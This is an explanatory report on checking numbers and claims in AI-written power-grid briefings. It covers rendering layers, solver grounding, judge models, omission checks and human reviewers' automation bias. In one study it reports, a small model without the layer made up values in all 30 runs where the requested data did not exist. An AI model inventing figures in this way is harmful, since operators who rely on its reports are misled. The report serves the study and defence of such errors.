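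Suppose an operator asks what Unit B will produce tomorrow morning. The model requests a tool and gives its settings, and the layer checks that the tool is on an approved list of nine and that the settings are valid. The tool then runs and returns a backend result, which may be a day of measurements or a full calculation of the network's state. A program reduces this result to a short summary by fixed rules, so the same data always give the same summary, and the model never receives the raw result. For a series of measurements, the summary contains values such as the highest and lowest points and the share of readings present. For a network calculation, it contains the number of limit violations and the worst-affected equipment.

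Each value in the summary reaches the model as a typed fact, a numbered item that binds the value to its variable, unit, time and the tool that produced it. The example plan might give these three:

| Identifier | Variable | Value | Time | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Unit A output | 120 MW | from 06:00 | Plan lookup |
| F2 | Unit B output | 85 MW | from 06:00 | Plan lookup |
| F3 | Units A and B, total output | 205 MW | from 06:00 | Plan lookup |

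The model may cite a fact but not alter it, so it writes "Unit B runs at {F2}." The layer replaces the identifier, a step called rendering. In a simplified layout, the operator reads:

Unit B runs at 85 MW (Unit B output, from 06:00).

The layer adds a results block below the answer. The block lists every cited fact and names the tool and its settings. If the model itself writes "Unit B runs at 85 MW", the layer withholds the whole answer and shows its own rendering of the summary instead, even though the number is correct. It does the same if the model cites a fact that doesn't exist.

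The layer also keeps missing measurements as missing and never converts them to zero. If fewer than half of the expected readings are present, the operator gets a notice that the data are incomplete instead of an answer.

This design prevents three of the six errors in the example briefing. The model cannot turn 85 into 58, add 120 and 85 to get 215, or label the battery's energy in megawatts. The wrong-record error can still occur, because the model can write "Unit A runs at {F2}". The operator would then read "Unit A runs at 85 MW (Unit B output, from 06:00)" and could see the mismatch from the label. "Reserve is adequate" passes because it contains no number. An answer that never mentions line L4 also passes, because the results block lists only the facts that the model cited.

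### How much difference the layer makes

All 331 answers in the main test were grounded. This mostly confirms that the software works as designed, because the model could not show the operator a number of its own. The layer withheld only four of the model's answers (1.2%). With no failures in 331 answers, the true success rate on tests of this kind is probably above 99.1% (0.991³³¹ ≈ 0.05).

The result did not depend on the model. The researchers repeated the tests with their usual model, Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters, and with three others of 20 to 35 billion, and all 796 answers were grounded. Mistral-Nemo completed the most ordinary tasks (92.5%), and the other three completed between 87.1% and 90.9%. This difference is weak evidence about the models themselves, because the team had developed the prompt with Mistral-Nemo.

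They also ran Mistral-Nemo without the layer. It had the same tools, but it received their raw output and wrote its answers directly.

| | With the layer | Without the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with every number supported | 199 of 199 | 107 of 273 (39.2%) |
| Ordinary tasks with the right tool and settings | 180 of 186 | 177 of 186 |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 172 of 186 | 88 of 186 |

The model chose its tools almost as well without the layer, so most of the damage came when it turned the results into text. It also gave more answers without the layer, partly because it answered when it should have stopped. In all 30 runs where the requested data did not exist, the model made up values.

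The 39.2% comes from Mistral-Nemo, a small model that had to find maxima and count violations in raw output, with each result cut off at 12,000 characters. The 273 answers include the runs with missing data and others that the layer would have stopped, and one unsupported number was enough to fail an answer. Mylonas and colleagues did not run a frontier model, one of the strongest available, under these conditions, so the figure does not show that such a model would get the numbers wrong in six of ten grid answers.

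A second experiment shows how much the results depend on the setup, even with the same model. The researchers kept the rest of the layer but switched off the two stages that deal with numbers, the summary and validation. Validation withholds an answer if it contains a number typed by the model. Each row covers 132 runs on numerical tasks.

| Summary | Validation | Drafts that broke the citing rule | Delivered answers with unsupported quantities | Tasks completed |
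|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 2 | 0 | 119 |
| Off | On | 60 | 0 | 113 |
| On | Off | 2 | 1 | 120 |
| Off | Off | 60 | 9 | 106 |

With both stages off, 9 of 132 answers (6.8%) contained unsupported quantities, compared with 94 of 186 answers to ordinary tasks (51%) in the test without any layer. Both tests used the same model, tools and raw data. The main difference affecting the numbers was that, with both stages off, the model still had typed facts and instructions to cite them. The 39.2% accuracy figure comes from one prompt, one small model and one way of feeding it data, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of "AI without safeguards" in general.

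The table also shows that the summary cuts the number of rule-breaking drafts from 60 to 2, and that validation catches the rest. Validation also withholds correct answers. Without the summary, it withheld 60 drafts, of which only 9 contained an unsupported quantity. Most of the others had copied a real value instead of citing it. Withholding a correct answer does little harm here because the operator gets the summary instead. With both stages on, one task in 132 went uncompleted because of it.

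### The right number for the wrong question

In each of the 310 ordinary runs in the main test, the model had to choose a tool and its settings. It chose wrongly in 11 runs (3.5%), but all 11 answers were still grounded.

- In five, the model fetched a similar series. Asked for the day-ahead forecast of total load, it returned the day-ahead forecast of generation. Asked about wind, it returned solar.
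- In three, it ran the network calculation for the neighbouring hour.
- In two, it started from the neighbouring day.
- In one, the operator wanted the three latest notifications and got the default number.

A stronger guarantee on the numbers does not prevent these errors, since software will render the solar forecast as faithfully as the wind forecast. Mylonas and colleagues argue that each error is visible because the answer names the variable, the time and the tool's settings. This is a real advantage over a sentence that gives only a number. But someone who asked about 14:00 has to notice that the answer is labelled 15:00, and the researchers have not yet tested whether operators do. They plan to test this and to keep a list of easily confused sources, so that the layer requests clarification before fetching one of them.

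A grounded number also depends on the assumptions of the tool that produced it. To calculate the state of the network, the Greek assistant divides the measured total load equally among the 20 load points in its network model. Real cities and villages do not share demand equally, so the loading it reports for a given line matches the tool's output but is only a rough estimate. Judging from the description, the results block names the tool but does not state this assumption.

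A further problem, when the output is a report rather than an answer, is that the model may choose different facts each time. In *Provenance Before Prose*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what they call a hybrid template, in which a language model chooses the values and software renders them. They had it write repeated reports on the same brain-scan statistics, changing only the random seed or the model. The overlap, meaning the numbers the compared reports shared as a percentage of all the different numbers in them, was only 61.1%. At that rate, two reports with ten numbers each would share seven or eight of them. Two shift leaders could therefore get noticeably different briefings from the same plan, even if both briefings were fully grounded.

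In one example, a comparison of people with and without obesity found 10,041 brain connections that differed between the groups, but only 8 remained after the researchers adjusted for body mass index. A report that gave only the first number would be accurate but badly misleading.

Fan and colleagues therefore set the claims before the model writes anything. A program turns the statistics into a list of claims, each with its source, its numbers, the direction of the effect and how strongly the text may state it. The claim about brain connections always includes 10,041 and 8, and it rules out phrases such as "independent obesity effect". Software prints the numbers, and the model writes only short connecting passages. The overlap rose by 37.4 percentage points, to 98.5%. On reports about clinical trials, the same method beat the hybrid template by 20.5 points.

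The measure slightly overstates repeatability because it treats numbers within 5% of each other as the same. More importantly, a perfectly repeatable report can still be incomplete. A control room could use this method to require a claim for every line above 90% of its limit, so that briefings include L4, but a 95% threshold would leave L4 out of every briefing.

None of these designs fully controls the model's wording. In the Greek assistant, the model still writes the commentary around the rendered facts, so "demand falls sharply after 18:00" or "no action is needed" can reach the operator unchecked. Fan and colleagues use instructions to limit the model's wording, and software supplies only the direction labels and numbers. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in SymGen, where a sentence with a correct reference can still be false.

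### Letting the model copy a trusted result

Many grid assistants take a less strict approach, in which the model gets its numbers from a trusted program but writes them into the answer itself. Rojas and colleagues state this approach most clearly in their "solver-grounded" rule, which lets a system report a number only if a trusted tool produced it and the final answer passes verification. Verification checks that the solution respects physical and operating limits and that the text repeats it correctly. If either check fails, the system must say so and give no numbers, which Rojas and colleagues call safe failure.

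They score the matching check with a simple formula:

Faith = (number of reported values with |r − z| ≤ ε) ÷ (all reported values)

Here r is the value in the text, z is the tool's value and ε is the tolerance, for example 1% for the power flowing through a line. A briefing with one wrong value among 30 scores 0.97 and fails, because the rule requires every value to pass. The formula works only if each r is already matched to the right z. Typed facts provide that match automatically, because the model cites only a label such as F2. Without typed facts, a program has to work out the match from the wording.

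The rule sets a standard for the result and leaves the method open. The Greek assistant would meet the part about copying by design, while an assistant that lets the model copy numbers has to demonstrate that it meets that part.

Rojas and colleagues tested such an assistant on power-flow calculations, with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as the model. They made 40 versions of each of four standard networks by randomly changing the loads and generator settings. When the models calculated the flows themselves, their average error per line on the largest network was 54 to 99 MW. When they could call a solver, the average error was at most about 0.0025 MW on every network.

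That is the average error from rounding to two decimal places, so there is no sign that these models miscopied anything. This is some of the best evidence that frontier models can pass on a solver's results faithfully. However, the scored answers appear to have been structured data, and copying values into structured data is easier than putting them into sentences.

The near-perfect balance between power entering and leaving each junction is weaker evidence of faithfulness than the paper suggests in presenting it as a further test. The calculation uses the solver's own solution, before any rounding for the answer, so the result would have been just as good if the model had garbled every number.

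Their second assistant schedules the charging of electric cars. Over 20 days of real charging data, it matched the solver on all five measures with both models tested. Without the solver, GPT-4o left 7.5 times as much energy undelivered. Its schedules cost less on average ($95.29 compared with $100.83) because they delivered less energy to the cars. A manager who saw only the cost in a briefing would have preferred the wrong schedule.

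Rojas and colleagues acknowledge that the rule has a limit, because some quantities have no trusted solver. They had language models forecast the output of wind turbines, and software could check only that each forecast contained 288 numbers between 0 and 1,500 kW. The best of the 48-hour forecasts passed these checks but was still off by 190 kW on average. Even a briefing that copies such a forecast exactly should present the figure as a forecast with a known error, not as a calculated result.

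*Grid-Orch* (Liu, Dong and Lian, 2026) describes a similar assistant from Oak Ridge National Laboratory for distribution grids, the local networks that deliver power to homes and businesses. It gives a language model 36 tools for running OpenDSS, an established simulator. On a standard test network with 123 junctions, the assistant found all 28 junctions where the voltage was too low. Its voltages were identical to those from an engineer's script that ran the simulator directly.

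This agreement is almost guaranteed because both routes run the same simulator on the same network. Liu, Dong and Lian note that it holds only if the model picks the right network, settings and sequence of steps. They warn that a model may choose a related but wrong tool or fill in settings that the user never gave, and they want engineers to review the results. Their paper reports demonstrations rather than repeated trials, so it gives no rate for such errors. The nearest available figure is the 3.5% from the Greek study, which comes from a small model with nine tools.

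Grid-Orch also keeps the model from writing some of the numbers. The model writes the text of the reply, but the charts beside it come straight from the simulator's output, and a panel shows the raw results of every tool call. An operator who doubts a voltage in the text can compare it with the chart. This is easier to build than typed facts, but it catches errors only if the operator makes that comparison.

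### What the guarantee costs

Symbolic references seem to reduce fluency only modestly. GPT-4's basketball reports scored 7.0 with references and 9.1 without them on BLEU, which measures how much wording a text shares with human-written reports. The gap shrank by more than half when GPT-4 first wrote ordinary text and then converted it to use references. On short biographies, references improved the score. BLEU is a crude measure of quality, and the models tested date from 2023.

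Some failures are more obvious to a reader. In up to 4% of the basketball reports, the software failed to fill one or more references and printed "undefined" instead. In a control room, a visible gap is better than a plausible wrong number, but operators would lose patience if gaps appeared every few weeks.

Someone also has to set formatting rules for the rendered numbers, including how to round each quantity without hiding a breached limit. Labels make the text longer and harder to read, as in "85 MW (Unit B output, from 06:00)" instead of "85 MW", and a paragraph with ten of them reads almost like a table.

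Derived figures are a bigger problem. With typed facts as the Greek study describes them, the model can give a total only if the summary already contains it. Without F3, it could report 120 MW and 85 MW but not their total, 205 MW. Likewise, it can say how much higher tomorrow's peak is than today's only if a programmer had that difference included in the summary.

SymGen is more flexible because a reference can contain a calculation, such as {unit_a.output + unit_b.output}, and software computes the result. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested this on 200 school mathematics problems with very large numbers. GPT-4 solved 64% when it wrote out its reasoning in words, 75% when it wrote calculations as references, and 79.5% when it wrote a full program. Today's models would score higher with all three methods.

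The software gets the arithmetic right, but the model selects which figures to add, so it can still leave the battery out of the total for 18:00. Showing the formula beside the total would at least make that omission easier to spot.

The checks add little computing time. In the Greek team's layer, they took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, while the language model took almost two seconds. The layer does take work to build and maintain, because every tool needs a list of valid settings, a summary, units, labels and a text to show when the model's answer is withheld. When a data supplier renames a field, someone has to update all of this.

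More tools let the assistant answer more questions, but give the model more chances to pick the wrong one. Liu, Dong and Lian expect tool choice to become less accurate as their list of tools grows and the descriptions start to overlap. A nightly briefing avoids most of this because it covers nearly the same items every night. A template can print its figures, leaving the language model for free-text notes and the questions operators ask during a shift.

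## Can other models check the claims around the numbers?

A program that compares figures with source records misses two of the six errors in the example briefing. "Reserve is adequate" contains no number, and the briefing omits line L4, so there is no sentence about it to check. Claims about causes, trends and comparisons can also be wrong even when every figure near them is right.

| Kind of claim | Example | What the plan contains |
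|---|---|---|
| Cause | "Line L4 is near its limit because Battery C is discharging" | Both events at 18:00, but nothing on the cause |
| Trend | "Supply keeps rising through the evening" | A rise at 17:00 and a fall at 19:00 |
| Comparison | "Battery C is the largest source at 18:00" | 40 MW, compared with 120 MW from Unit A |
| Judgement | "The network is safe at 18:00" | Nothing on what happens if a line or unit fails |

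Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, found that such claims were the main problem when AI tools answered a journalist's questions. They gave ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM up to 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about the US litigation over TikTok and asked five questions ranging from broad to very specific. Of 40 responses, 12 (30%) contained at least one hallucination, but hardly any involved a wrong number.

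Most of the errors were of two types. The tools described documents in ways the text didn't support, for example by stating that an article was "written for a general audience". They also presented opinions as facts, including a senator's view of TikTok's dangers. A grid briefing could similarly turn "the owner expects Unit B back by noon" into "Unit B returns at noon".

The sample is too small for a precise rate. One researcher labelled all the responses, and they cover one topic. NotebookLM, which cites passages from the documents, had errors in 2 of 15 responses, while ChatGPT and Gemini each had errors in 40%. (The results section seems to swap the counts for those two tools, which doesn't affect either percentage.)

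### Splitting the text into claims

Many checkers start by having a language model split the text into single claims, because a sentence can be partly right and a single verdict would hide that. "Unit B runs at 85 MW from 06:00, and reserve is adequate" contains three claims, about Unit B's output, its starting time and the reserve. The checker compares each claim with the source separately. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) compares its own checker with FActScore, a 2023 method that splits a text in this way and calculates what share of its facts a source such as Wikipedia supports.

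Checking a long text in smaller pieces helps most when one detail is wrong. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a commercial checker that asks three models questions and combines their answers. On summaries of full-length news articles, the checker caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims, while one of its three models, reading each summary as a whole, caught 21. The checker was right on 15 claims that this model got wrong, and eight of those depended on reading the summary one sentence at a time.

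The splitting step can introduce errors of its own. A model may correct a mistake while rewriting a claim, so the checker never receives the mistake. Oukelmoun and colleagues tell their model to copy claims word for word to prevent this, but a copied claim such as "it reaches 92% of its limit" may no longer show which line "it" refers to.

### Entailment models

An entailment model is a fairly small model that does one job. Given a source text and a claim, it returns three probabilities, for support, contradiction and neither. Oukelmoun and colleagues use one with 435 million parameters. Their program cuts the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, which gives up to 31 overlapping pieces, and compares the claim with each one. The claim's score is

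score = highest probability of support − highest probability of contradiction

The two probabilities may come from different pieces. "Unit B runs at 58 MW" might get 0.02 for support and 0.95 for contradiction, for a score of −0.93. "Reserve is adequate" might get 0.02 and 0.01, for a score of 0.01, because nothing in the plan supports or contradicts it. A score near zero therefore suggests that a claim is unsupported, while a negative score suggests that it is contradicted.

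To judge a whole text, the program multiplies the scores of its n claims, takes the nth root and subtracts the result from one. It flags the text if the answer is above 0.5 or if any claim scores zero or less.

This rule is strict about contradictions, but it can miss an unsupported claim in a long text. Suppose "Reserve is adequate" scores 0.01 and every other claim scores 0.95. With three other claims, the text scores 0.70 and the program flags it, but with nine others it scores 0.40 and passes. A control room should look at the score of each claim rather than one score for the whole briefing.

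Entailment models can also be confidently wrong. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), one model's median probability of support was 0.986 for claims with known errors, compared with 0.995 for correct claims. Used in the simplest way, the model found 64% of the errors. Organizing its verdicts into a graph that links each claim to its evidence raised this to 92.7%. A large language model given the same source found 91.5%. The graph did better on text written from data, which is encouraging for operational reports.

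However, the graph produced an average of 5.6 false alarms per correct answer, and the language model produced 7.5. The graph also failed on summaries that reworded their source, flagging 92% of the correct ones as well as 96% of the hallucinated ones. It would work better on briefings that stay close to the wording of the records than on free commentary.

### A language model as judge

Engineers can instead use a general language model as a judge. They give it the source, the claim and instructions, and it returns a verdict, usually with a reason. Unlike an entailment model, it can follow detailed rules, such as accepting "the evening peak" as a match for "17:00 to 19:00".

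A model judging an answer needs to see the source. In one example from Kumar and colleagues, an assistant had three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, and answered that the passages did not give the cost. A judge with only this answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also had the passages, it pointed out that the first one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

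The researchers measured this effect by balanced accuracy, the average of two rates: the share of unsupported claims a judge catches and the share of supported claims it passes. Random guessing would score 50%. Three judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, so a team should make sure the judge gets the right records before paying for a stronger model.

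Giving the judge some other kinds of material makes it less accurate. When Kumar and colleagues added a good human-written summary to the source article, the share of correct sentences the judge wrongly flagged rose from 31% to 70%. The judge apparently treated anything missing from the summary as unsupported. Giving a judge last night's approved briefing as an example of a good answer could cause the same problem.

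A poorly informed judge can also make a text worse if a model revises it in response to the judge's complaints. In a test of following instructions, responses met 84% of the requirements before revision, 70% after a revision based on complaints from a judge that had not been given the requirements, and 87% after a request to revise with no complaints.

Even judges with the source make many mistakes. *The FACTS Leaderboard* compares the two judges behind its Grounding scores with human ratings of 320 responses. The published precision and recall correspond to these counts:

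| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught (of 68) | Grounded responses wrongly flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 245 responses as grounded, close to the human count of 252, but it was wrong about 77 of the responses it judged. A judge like this may be good enough to estimate a model's average but still be unreliable on a single report. Both judges date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

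The benchmark's judges also reject answers too vague to be useful, such as "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." Without this step, a model could raise its score by giving almost no information. A control room needs a similar rule because "some lines will be busy this evening" would otherwise pass every check.

### Asking the same model again

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) popularized a method of checking claims that needs no source. Software asks a model the same question several times, with random token sampling on, and compares the answers. If five answers put tomorrow's reserve at 45, 60, 80, 110 and 200 MW, the model is probably guessing.

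Comparing drafts can't detect an error that the model makes every time. If each draft contains the same error with probability p, and the drafts are independent, then all k drafts contain it with probability pᵏ. For five drafts, this is 0.2% when p = 0.3, so at least one draft will almost always lack the error, but 95% when p = 0.99. A misleading column heading could easily produce the same wrong figure in all five drafts, because it is in the prompt for each one. "Reserve is adequate" could also appear in all five, even if the data don't support it, because briefings usually include such a line.

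Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this weakness in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's wrong answers and sampled 15 more answers to each question. If all 16 had the same meaning, they called the error self-consistent. They scored detectors by the probability of rating a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. A detector based on disagreement scored 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

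Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly. Repeated sampling may therefore become less useful as models improve. The questions tested knowledge from training, so the results don't show how often a model with the plan in its prompt repeats an error.

### Judges that share the writer's errors

A different model may not repeat the mistake. In the same study, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made only 9.6% of the errors that Qwen2.5-14B consistently made. But these are fairly weak models, and stronger models seem to share more errors with each other.

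*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade the others, the grades were too high for models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same company.

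Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated how much several judges add. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten small judge models with a correlation of ρ = 0.21 were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

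Two independent judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong in 0.64% of cases. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong in about 5% of cases, so the second judge repeats more than half of the first one's errors. Agreement among leading models is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. The judges in this study had to choose the better of two responses, and their errors may overlap less when they only have to compare a claim with a record.

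Using a different type of model may not help either. Decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, are cheaper and faster than language models, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of one such model, Jev. In medicine, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT-based judge may give high marks to GPT-written notes because both models miss the same errors. A judge from another company is still a sensible choice, but the control room should test it on briefings with errors planted by its own staff.

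### Current scores and false alarms

Progress has been slow on LLM-AggreFact, the main public benchmark for grounding checkers, which contains 29,320 human-labelled claims from 11 datasets. MiniCheck, a small model, is one of the best-known checkers. It matches GPT-4 at one four-hundredth of the cost, according to *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026). *HalluGuard* (2025) reports an average balanced accuracy of 77.4% for a version with 7 billion parameters. In November 2026, Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells GauntletScore, reported 79.5% for their system, level with the best published checker.

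Claims that contain figures are harder for models to check. *FISCAL* (2025) tested MiniCheck on financial claims and found that extra training on such claims helped most on the study's own data.

| Test set | MiniCheck-7B, accuracy | After financial training |
|---|---|---|
| FISCAL's own data | 71.7% | 86.7% |
| FinDVer | 69.2% | 75.6% |
| Fin-Fact | 58.6% | 62.6% |

Guessing would score about 50% on the first two sets. A checker bought for general documents could therefore do badly on grid data, and one that scores well on examples like its training data may do worse when the format changes.

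Balanced accuracy also doesn't show how many flags are false alarms. RAGTruth, the largest dataset in LLM-AggreFact, includes text written from data. GauntletScore's balanced accuracy on it is 87.8%. It caught about 1,150 of the 1,269 unsupported claims, a recall of 91%, but it also flagged about 2,280 of the 15,102 supported ones, so its precision, the share of its flags that were right, was only 34%.

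As with figures, precision falls further when errors are rarer. If q is the share of claims that are unsupported, r is the recall and f is the share of supported claims that the checker wrongly flags, then

precision = (r × q) ÷ (r × q + f × (1 − q))

In RAGTruth, q is 7.8%. Suppose a nightly briefing has 20 claims and only 1% of claims are unsupported. Over 100 nights, 20 of the 2,000 claims would be unsupported. At GauntletScore's rates on RAGTruth, the checker would catch 18 of those 20 and wrongly flag about 300 of the other 1,980. About 94% of its flags would be false, and with three false flags a night, people would learn to ignore it.

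One of GauntletScore's component models is more lenient. At that model's rates, the control room would get about 145 false alarms and catch 16 of the 20 errors. For half of all flags to be right, a checker with GauntletScore's recall could wrongly flag only 0.9% of supported claims. GauntletScore wrongly flagged 15.1% of them on RAGTruth.

### Checking for omissions

Splitting a briefing into claims can't reveal that L4 is missing, because no claim mentions it. The check has to start from the data.

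Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) tried to do this in *COVERAGE-TRACE* without deciding in advance what a summary should contain. Their software changes one fact in the source and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the same summary. If L4's loading is changed from 92% to 60%, a briefing that reports 92% should become much less probable, while one that omits L4 should hardly be affected. In tests on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, the method scored only 0.59 to 0.62 after the researchers allowed for harmless rewording. Guessing would score 0.5.

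A list of required facts gives the checker something more definite to look for. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested this on clinical notes. A checker first lists facts from the consultation, then asks whether the note includes each one. Its accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the list. A simple version listed about 62 facts per consultation without selecting the important ones, and wrongly flagged 98.7% of complete notes. With a better threshold, the same version caught 20.9% of notes with an omission and flagged 10% of complete ones. Even the study's best method missed almost two-thirds of the incomplete notes when it was set to keep false alarms low enough for practical use.

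The list can also come from what people have included in the past. *OmitEHR* (Lin, 2026) trained a model on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common. The model predicts which sentences in a patient's record belong in a summary and shows the reviewer any that the draft leaves out. Each check costs 3 to 13 cents and takes under 20 seconds. In a control room, this approach could miss a rare but dangerous event, since past briefings would contain few examples of it.

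Grid operators can write much of the list as fixed rules, such as the 90% threshold for line loading. A program can then look for L4 and its loading in the text, and flag either one if it is missing. A model is more useful for the free-text notes on outage requests, because a briefing might phrase "access road flooded" in many ways.

### Which claims to leave to a model

Software can check some of the claims around the figures as well as the figures themselves. For "supply keeps rising," it can check that each value is higher than the one before, and for "largest source," it can compare the three outputs. An engineer can also set a rule that allows the word "safe" only if a named study has passed. To test whether Battery C causes the loading on L4, software can rerun the solver without the battery instead of relying on a language model's judgment.

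*TopBench* (2026), a benchmark for predictions from tables, follows a similar order when checking whether a judge has reported a model's answer faithfully. A program first tries to match the values and words. If this fails, a language model decides whether two phrases, such as "skyrocketed" and "increased significantly", mean the same thing.

The same order suits a briefing. A model is most useful where the meaning depends on wording, such as an opinion stated as fact, a planned switching operation described as complete, or a judgement that no rule covers. For each flag, it should quote the claim and either cite the relevant record or state that it found none. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, requiring citations reduced false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per correct answer.

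A judge model shouldn't be able to clear a figure that a program has flagged. In the study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted more unsupported numbers than the program did. But the program needs structured records. GauntletScore applies a rule about numbers to ordinary documents, where it rejected 107 supported claims and caught only 29 unsupported ones.

Giving the judge model fewer claims also reduces its false alarms. If software checks 15 of the 20 claims in a nightly briefing and the judge checks only the other five, then at GauntletScore's rates the judge would raise about three false alarms every four nights instead of three every night.

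## How well do human reviewers catch the errors that remain?

Every design so far leaves some checking to a person. A model can cite the wrong typed fact, a judge model raises false alarms that someone has to dismiss, and the Greek grid team has not yet tested whether operators notice a wrong label. The number of errors in the delivered reports therefore depends on how well people check. In experiments with known errors, reviewers often miss at least a third.

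### Checking a figure or approving a text

To verify "Unit B runs at 85 MW from 06:00", a reviewer has to open the plan, find Unit B's row and compare the value, the unit of measurement and the time. For a total, the reviewer also has to decide which rows belong in it and add them up. To find omissions, the reviewer has to go through the plan separately and check what is missing from the text. At 20 seconds per figure, checking a briefing with 30 figures takes ten minutes, not counting the search for omissions.

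Approving a text is much quicker, because the reviewer just reads it for anything that looks odd. An experienced operator would question 850 MW for Unit B, but probably not 58 MW or "Reserve is adequate". Both kinds of review end with the same signature, so the sign-off doesn't show which one took place.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft, a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings. One checks it against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes, leaving both errors in the brief. If only time is measured, the second analyst appears to have saved more.

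### Automation bias

Psychologists studied automation bias in simulated cockpits long before language models existed. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other available evidence, or even when that evidence contradicts it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes two resulting errors. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it, as when a shift leader overlooks L4 because the briefing omits it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine, as when a shift leader acts on "58 MW" even though the plan is open on the next screen.

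Skitka had 80 students fly a simple simulator, in which they tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. They knew the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
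|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the six unannounced events | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid improved overall performance, but students who had it missed events that almost everyone without it noticed. On average, they underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

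In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Some students worked in pairs, some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, and some learned in training that they must check each instruction. None of these significantly reduced commission or omission errors. Training that explained automation bias cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but omission errors stayed at about 1.85 out of six in every condition. Adding "check all figures before use" to the foot of a briefing will therefore probably prevent few errors.

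### What reviewers catch in professional documents

Medicine has the most direct evidence on AI drafts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* collects several results on human reviewers.

| Reviewers | What they had to find | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | Planted factual errors and omissions | About a quarter to a third of each |
| Clinicians with the source beside the text | Omissions | 50.4% |
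| Twelve radiologists | Missing words that the report's own wording can reveal | 42% to 92%, average 61.8% |

The physicians took part in Biro and colleagues' (2025) study of AI-drafted messages to patients. The 50.4% comes from the CARE study, and the paper that collects these results calls it an optimistic upper bound. The radiologists had an easier task than someone checking a briefing for omissions, because a missing word often makes a sentence read strangely, while a briefing without L4 reads normally.

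The physicians missed wrong content and omissions about equally often, but the judge models in the same paper missed omissions more often. When the judges scored a faulty note and its correct version, they gave the faulty one a lower score 79% to 94% of the time if it contained added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% of the time if it had an omission. Guessing would give 50%. Human reviewers and judge models therefore differ in which errors they tend to miss, though neither reliably detects omissions.

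Trained staff also miss errors in documents written by people. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt cases in Los Angeles in which the court had ruled against a defendant who never responded. Court attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements, and the files average 55 pages. In 4% of the audited cases, a defect should have blocked the judgment entirely; in 10%, the amount should have been lower; and in 32%, the creditor should have had to correct errors before the court ruled.

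The audit did not include cases the attorneys had rejected, so these figures are not miss rates. But the assistants who did the audit took 14.1 minutes per case, more than three times as long as the attorneys. A control room that gives its reviewers a fraction of the time they need to verify a briefing should expect similar results.

### SymGen's reader study

Links from each figure to its source record should make checking easier, and Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested this with SymGen, their method for writing text with symbolic references. They checked five GPT-4 basketball summaries by hand, then made three faulty versions of each by swapping one reference for another whose value differed by no more than two. In a practice example, the text gave Stephen Curry 38 points instead of 37 because the reference pointed to his team's three-point shooting percentage.

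Sixty people recruited through Prolific, an online research platform, did three practice rounds and then judged whether each of four summaries matched its data table. Each summary had a 50% chance of being faulty. Two of the four had links between the text and the table, so hovering over a number showed its field's name and highlighted its entry. Readers were timed on each decision and earned extra pay for correct answers.

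| | With links | Without links |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to decide | 1.98 minutes | 2.50 minutes |
| Confidence in the answer (1 to 5) | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Ease of deciding (1 to 5) | 4.14 | 3.63 |

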